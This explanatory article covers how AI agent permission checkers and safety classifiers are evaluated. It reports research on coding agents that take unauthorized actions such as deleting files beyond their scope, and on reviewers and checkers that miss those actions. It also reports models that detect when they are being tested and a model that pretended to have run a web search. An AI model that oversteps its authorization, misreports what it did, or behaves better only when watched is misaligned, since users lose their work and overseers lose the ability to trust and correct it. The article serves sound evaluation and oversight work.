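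OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most actions in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a command can affect. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing agent that checks requests to act outside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 99.1% of actions that users had approved themselves, and it may have been right to block some of the rest. It missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had also found such behavior outside tests, where agents had treated routine instructions as wider permission.

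An independent test found much higher error rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's permission checker approved 54% of the unauthorized actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Codex's checker blocked a smaller share of unauthorized actions (7%) than of authorized ones (10%), so its decisions were no better than chance.

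The main cause was missing information. For 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions, the rule that prohibited them appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A user might ask for the removal of old files in a certain range without adding that only their own files should go. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the permitted environment, owner and component or branches, and ran the checkers again on the same actions:

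| Checker | Missed, before | Missed, after | Wrongly blocked, before | Wrongly blocked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold can't achieve. Switching to a stronger model didn't help in the same way, and Codex's and Qwen Code's checkers missed slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which the software counts as a block. On another set of 224 authorized actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

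The added sentences came from the same rules that defined the correct answers, so users who write their own will probably gain less. The tasks were also chosen to leave the limits unclear, which explains much of the difference from the companies' figures on everyday work. The agents themselves also behaved better, and none of the three proposed an unauthorized action when they repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) found that removing the statement of consent from otherwise identical tasks raised Claude Code's rate of unauthorized behavior from 0% to 17.1%.

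### An approval policy with about 19 questions a day

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask in the other three.

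Suppose a team of ten developers has agents that take 10,000 actions a day, with the same 720 outside the sandbox. The team sorts these by how clearly the user authorized them and how hard they are to undo. The other figures here are invented. An action has a 0.01% chance of being unauthorized if the user named both the action and its target, 5% if it merely follows from the user's goal, and 40% if the owner or scope is unclear. An unauthorized action does 2 units of harm if it is easy to undo, 20 if it is hard to undo, and 1,000 if it is impossible to undo. Blocking an action does about 0.5 units of harm, since the agent can often find another way.

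Multiplying the chance by the harm gives the expected harm of each action, shown in parentheses after the number of actions:

| | User named it | Follows from the goal | Scope unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | 560 (0.0002): run | 60 (0.1): run | 10 (0.8): block |
| Costly to undo | 50 (0.002): run | 15 (1): block | 3 (8): block |
| Impossible to undo | 15 (0.1): run | 5 (50): ask | 2 (400): ask |

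The agent runs any action with an expected harm below 0.5. After a block, it looks for another way and asks only if it finds none. If it finds none as often as in OpenAI's breakdown, 28 blocks lead to 12 questions. The seven doubtful actions that nobody can undo go straight to a person, which makes 19 questions a day, or about two per developer. Manual approval would lead to 72 questions a day per developer.

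The agent shouldn't look for another way around those seven, because each new attempt is another chance for the check to miss an unauthorized action. If a check misses 17% of unauthorized actions and its misses are independent, it has a 43% chance of missing at least one of three such attempts.

Those seven actions also account for 95% of the expected harm if everything runs. An approver who catches only 17% of unauthorized actions would leave most of that harm in place, so approving any of the seven should take more than a single click. The request should show the target, its owner and what will be lost, and the user should have to type the target's name or run the command personally. Anthropic does something similar for sending code or secrets outside the company. Its check always blocks this, so users have to leave auto mode or do it themselves.

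The team should label a sample of actions from each cell and use the results to replace the invented probabilities. It should also back up the files in the sandbox, because an agent can still delete a day's work there without any check.

The team can cut the number of questions further by writing down what its agents may touch. Yang and colleagues needed only eight different sentences for their 128 tasks, so a team could write such rules once for each kind of work instead of answering the same question every day. If the rules settled four fifths of the cases with unclear scope, the ten developers would together get about 13 questions a day instead of 19.

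## How to check that errors have fallen

Thresholds, reviews and approval rules all depend on estimated error rates, so a team has to measure those rates again after every change. It needs a boundary test set, made up mostly of borderline cases, to compare how well two systems separate acceptable from unacceptable behavior, and a random test set, drawn from real use, to estimate how many errors to expect.

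### Why one test set isn't enough

Suppose a new system makes half as many errors as the old one. If the error rate on a boundary set falls from 10% to 5%, a team needs about 430 cases per system for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the rate in random traffic falls from 0.05% to 0.025%, the team needs about 94,000 cases per system. However, the boundary set's 5% can't be converted into an error count for real traffic, because the team chose how many hard cases to include.

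A hard test set can also be a poor guide to how error rates will change in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method behind OpenAI's harassment forecast, in which a new model rewrites replies from random past conversations. They compared it with OpenAI's sets of challenging prompts on kinds of misbehavior whose real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Where the two could be compared, the random conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the challenging prompts did little better than chance, at 54%.

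The way companies choose challenging prompts may partly explain an apparent drop in errors. They often collect cases that earlier models got wrong. Suppose an old system fails on each of 1,000 borderline requests with probability 20%. The team collects the 200 or so failures and tests an identical copy of the system on them. The copy fails on about 40, so errors seem to have fallen by 80% even though the system hasn't changed. The team can avoid this by choosing cases without regard to which system failed on them, and running the old system again on the same cases.

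The exact McNemar test suits this comparison. It counts only the cases that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new system fixes 40 errors and introduces 20, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only 1.3% of the time. If it fixes 8 and introduces 4, chance would do so 39% of the time, although the proportions are the same.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses this test to compare the model with its predecessor. The share of acceptable replies fell from 86.7% to 70.3% on gore, a statistically significant drop, and from 100% to 94.3% on extremism, which was not significant. Because the predecessor had no failures on extremism, six new ones would have been significant at the usual 5% level. If OpenAI used that level and scored one reply per conversation, the new model failed at most five times, so the extremism set had at most about 88 conversations.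 A non-significant result on so small a set doesn't show that the two models are equally safe.

Real conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as a test. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. The copies labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that behaves better when it notices a test would therefore score too well on traditional tests.

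Error rates still need to be measured after release, even when old conversations have been replayed beforehand. For GPT-5.4, the replay method predicted rates no better overall than assuming they would not change. Its worst error was on a behavior in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product.

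### How to recover the real rate from an enriched sample

An enriched sample deliberately contains more likely errors than ordinary traffic does. A team can still estimate the real error count from it if it knows the chance that each request had of entering the sample. Each error found then counts as one divided by that chance:

estimated errors = Σ 1/πᵢ

Here πᵢ is the chance that request i entered the sample, and the sum runs over the errors found.

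Suppose a system handles a million requests. The team labels 1,000 of the 20,000 requests closest to the threshold, and 1,000 of all the others:

| Group | Requests | Labeled | Errors found | Weight of each error | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the threshold | 20,000 | 1,000 | 120 | 20 | 2,400 |
| All others | 980,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 980 | 1,960 |

The estimate is 4,360 errors, or 0.44%. Without the weights, the estimated rate would be 122 errors in 2,000 labels, or 6.1%, which is 14 times too high.

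Most of the uncertainty comes from the larger group, where the two errors found are consistent with a total of anywhere from about 240 to 7,100. The estimate for the smaller group is accurate to within about 400 errors. The standard error of the combined total, a measure of how far the estimate typically misses, is about 1,400. A random sample of 2,000 requests would do almost as well, with a standard error of about 1,470.

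The team can estimate the total more precisely by dividing its labels in proportion to each group's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. Here, about 250 labels would go near the threshold and 1,750 elsewhere, which lowers the standard error to about 1,125. Last month's error rates are good enough for this calculation.

Pinterest uses a more refined version of this method every day, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). It estimates the share of views that go to posts that break a given rule. Posts are sampled with probability proportional to their views times a risk score, and a language model labels them. This found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels.

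Relying too heavily on the risk score when selecting posts makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, multiplying each post's chance of selection by its score made the 95% interval 46% narrower, but multiplying by the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. With the fourth power, a violation with a low score has almost no chance of selection, so if one is selected, it represents a very large number of posts in the estimate.

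The same problem arises with confident errors. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines groups with score-based weights and compares the result with random sampling. On a set of handwritten digits where the classifier erred 1% of the time, the combined method's estimate from 100 labels had a ninth of the mean squared error of random sampling. On breast cancer data, the weights alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but the weights and groups together did better. On another set of digits, the weights worked better without the groups. A team should therefore try its design on old data with known labels before relying on it.

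### How many requests the random set needs

If the true rate of false refusals is p, the chance of seeing none in n acceptable requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.05% and n = 6,000, this chance is 5%. Finding no false refusals in 6,000 acceptable requests therefore supports a rate below 0.05% at 95% confidence. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues measured a total flag rate of 0.05%.

A sample with no errors gives only an upper limit. To estimate the rate itself, the team has to see some errors:

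| Errors found | 95% range | Requests needed at a rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 to 18 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 200,000 |
| 400 | 362 to 441 | 800,000 |

Quadrupling the sample only halves the relative uncertainty, so 100 errors is a reasonable target for most teams.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested the first version of Anthropic's classifiers on a smaller sample of 5,000 random conversations. Refusals rose by 19 conversations, or 0.38 percentage points, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.23% to 0.59%. The sample was large enough to show that the classifiers added few refusals, but not to distinguish 0.3% from 0.5%.

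These ranges assume that the requests are independent. If one customer's software sends the same wrongly refused request 80 times, the team has found only one problem, so it should count customers as well as requests.

### Why missed violations are harder to count

Every false refusal is among the refused requests, so if a system refuses 500 requests in a million, reviewers can count the false refusals by reading those 500. The missed violations are unmarked among the other 999,500. At the rate OpenAI forecast for harassment, 8.6 per 100,000 replies, reviewers would have to label about 1.2 million replies to find 100 violations.

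User reports are not enough to show that errors have fallen. Dobi and colleagues found that their estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed reports, and they note that some users don't report content they went looking for.

Few teams can pay people to label a million replies, so a language model usually does it, and its own errors then distort the count. Let θ be the true share of violations, r the share of them that the labeler catches, and f the share of acceptable cases it wrongly calls violations. The measured share is

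rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose 1,000 of a million replies are violations, the labeler catches 90% of them, and f, the share of acceptable replies it wrongly flags as violations, is 0.1%. It flags 900 real violations and 999 acceptable replies, so the measured violation rate is 0.19% instead of 0.1%, and more than half of the flagged replies are acceptable.

If the team knows r and f, it can subtract f from the measured share and divide by r − f, which gives 0.1% again. But a small mistake about f can make the result far too high. If f is really 0.15% and the team believes it is 0.1%, the corrected figure is 56% too high. It's safer to have people check every reply that the labeler flagged as a violation. In this example there are only 1,899, and the remaining error comes from the 10% of violations that the labeler missed.

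Some failures are too rare for these checks to catch reliably. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. They suggest sampling more heavily where failures seem likely, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This won't reveal failures that depend on abilities the old conversations never called for, so teams still need people who try to provoke them.

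### HaloGuard's review of its own failures

Once a team has a list of errors, it has to ask whether the labels are right. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open classifier for prompts by the company Astroware AI, includes an unusually detailed check. The developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which the model disagreed with English safety benchmarks, and they judged each one against the written policy they had used to build the model:

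| Verdict | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's label was wrong | 731 | 51.5% |
| The model was wrong | 648 | 45.6% |
| Controversial under the policy | 41 | 2.9% |

The developers attributed 77% of the apparent missed violations, but only 3% of the apparent false refusals, to wrong labels in the benchmark. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

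Its false refusal rate also fell, from 4.3% to 3.2%. The developers attribute nearly all of this fall to the relabeled prompts, which increased the number of safe prompts. For this explanation to hold, the benchmarks would have to contain more than four harmful prompts for every safe one, but the failure counts suggest roughly equal numbers. Averaging over several benchmarks might explain part of this discrepancy.

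The developers judged their own model by their own policy, but they don't seem to have simply favored it, since they accepted 97% of the apparent false refusals as real errors. A policy more permissive than the benchmarks may better explain their results, because it would lead them to excuse misses and count false refusals as errors, as they did. For example, they relabeled requests for a joke about men and a stand-up routine about women from harmful to safe, though another company could reasonably keep the original labels.

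The review also covered only cases where the model and the benchmark disagreed. If both made the same mistake, the case still counts as a success, so this kind of correction tends to lower the measured error rate. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases where the two agree, without seeing the model's verdict.

Still, the small number of controversial cases is evidence that most of a good classifier's remaining errors are not ambiguous. After setting aside the benchmark's mistakes, the developers called only 6% of the remaining 689 failures controversial. Some of the 731 supposed labeling mistakes may be real disputes, but even if all of them were, the developers would still have found 648 clear errors by their own standard, and better training could reduce those.

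### How GLiGuard's error analysis compares

In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a much smaller classifier but gave no counts. They read a selection of its errors on five benchmarks and attributed a "substantial share" to doubtful labels. Unlike the HaloGuard developers, they found many doubtful labels of both kinds, safe and unsafe. One benchmark labels a request to find a hit man as safe, and a prompt asking for Frodo Baggins's driver's license number is labeled unsafe.

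Some labels were impossible to predict from the text. For example, the prompt "Yes, that is the one" came from a longer conversation, and the labelers had apparently judged all of it. Missing context also makes human labelers disagree.

The real errors followed two patterns. GLiGuard flagged harmless sentences because of alarming words, such as "charge" in a question about charging people for a newsletter, and it missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories. A team can use such examples to decide what to train on next, but they don't support Zaratiana and colleagues' conclusion that the true false positive rate is lower than the measured one. Supporting it would require counting the doubtful labels and checking the cases where GLiGuard and the benchmark agreed.

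### Improvements that mislead

A lower miss rate may only mean that the system refuses more of everything. The political training that raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 2% to 74% would look like a success on a test with only harmful prompts. GLiGuard's developers tried adding two detectors, either of which could override a "safe" verdict. The F1 score rose from 93.4 to 98.7 on SimpleSafetyTests and from 95.8 to 99.3 on HarmBench, both of which consist largely of clearly harmful prompts. On OpenAI's moderation set, which has more borderline prompts, false positives lowered F1 from 73.0 to 66.9. The average over five benchmarks still rose from 87.0 to 87.3, so this drop would not have been visible from the average alone. The developers kept only one of the detectors.

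A model may also improve only on prompts phrased like those in its training data, and test prompts from the same generator won't reveal this. HaloGuard's developers keep each original prompt in the same part of the data as its harmless counterpart, rewordings and translations, so that no version of a training prompt appears in the test. The model could still recognize the generator's style. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data.

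A team that tunes its system to one benchmark also adopts that benchmark's policy, as the results for Qwen3Guard's two modes suggested. Training HaloGuard to eliminate all its apparent misses would have taught it to refuse jokes about men. So the labels for the final test have to follow the team's own policy.

Finally, the requests can change. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. If errors fall by a fifth in the month after a release, the cause may be that people send different requests during the school holidays. Running the old system on a small random share of traffic during the same weeks, and comparing the two error rates, removes most of this doubt.

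### A checklist for accepting a system

1. **Both sides.** Count false refusals and missed violations separately, at the threshold the team will actually use. If one rises while the other falls, multiply each by its harm and by how often such cases occur before deciding. For an agent, count actions instead of requests, and list every irreversible error individually.
2. **Fresh pairs.** Run the old and new systems on the same boundary pairs, which neither has trained on and which include recent requests. Count the errors fixed and the errors introduced on each side of the line.
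3. **Real traffic.** Estimate both error counts from a random or correctly weighted sample. Give a 95% interval for each, and base the decision on the unfavorable end.
4. **Subjects and languages.** Choose the most important groups in advance and sample enough from each. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flags 24% of safe prompts across languages, but the rate is 16% for its European and Semitic group and 69% for Indic languages. With 200 groups, about ten will show a significant change by chance, so test those again.
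5. **Labels.** Have people from outside the development team check the errors and a sample of the apparent successes against the policy. They shouldn't know which system produced which decision.
6. **Persistent users.** Let testers reword refused requests and try again, and report how often they succeed within a fixed number of attempts.
7. **After release.** Repeat the random sample after a few weeks, when users have learned what the system refuses and changed how they ask. Keep the old system available until the new one has passed this test too.
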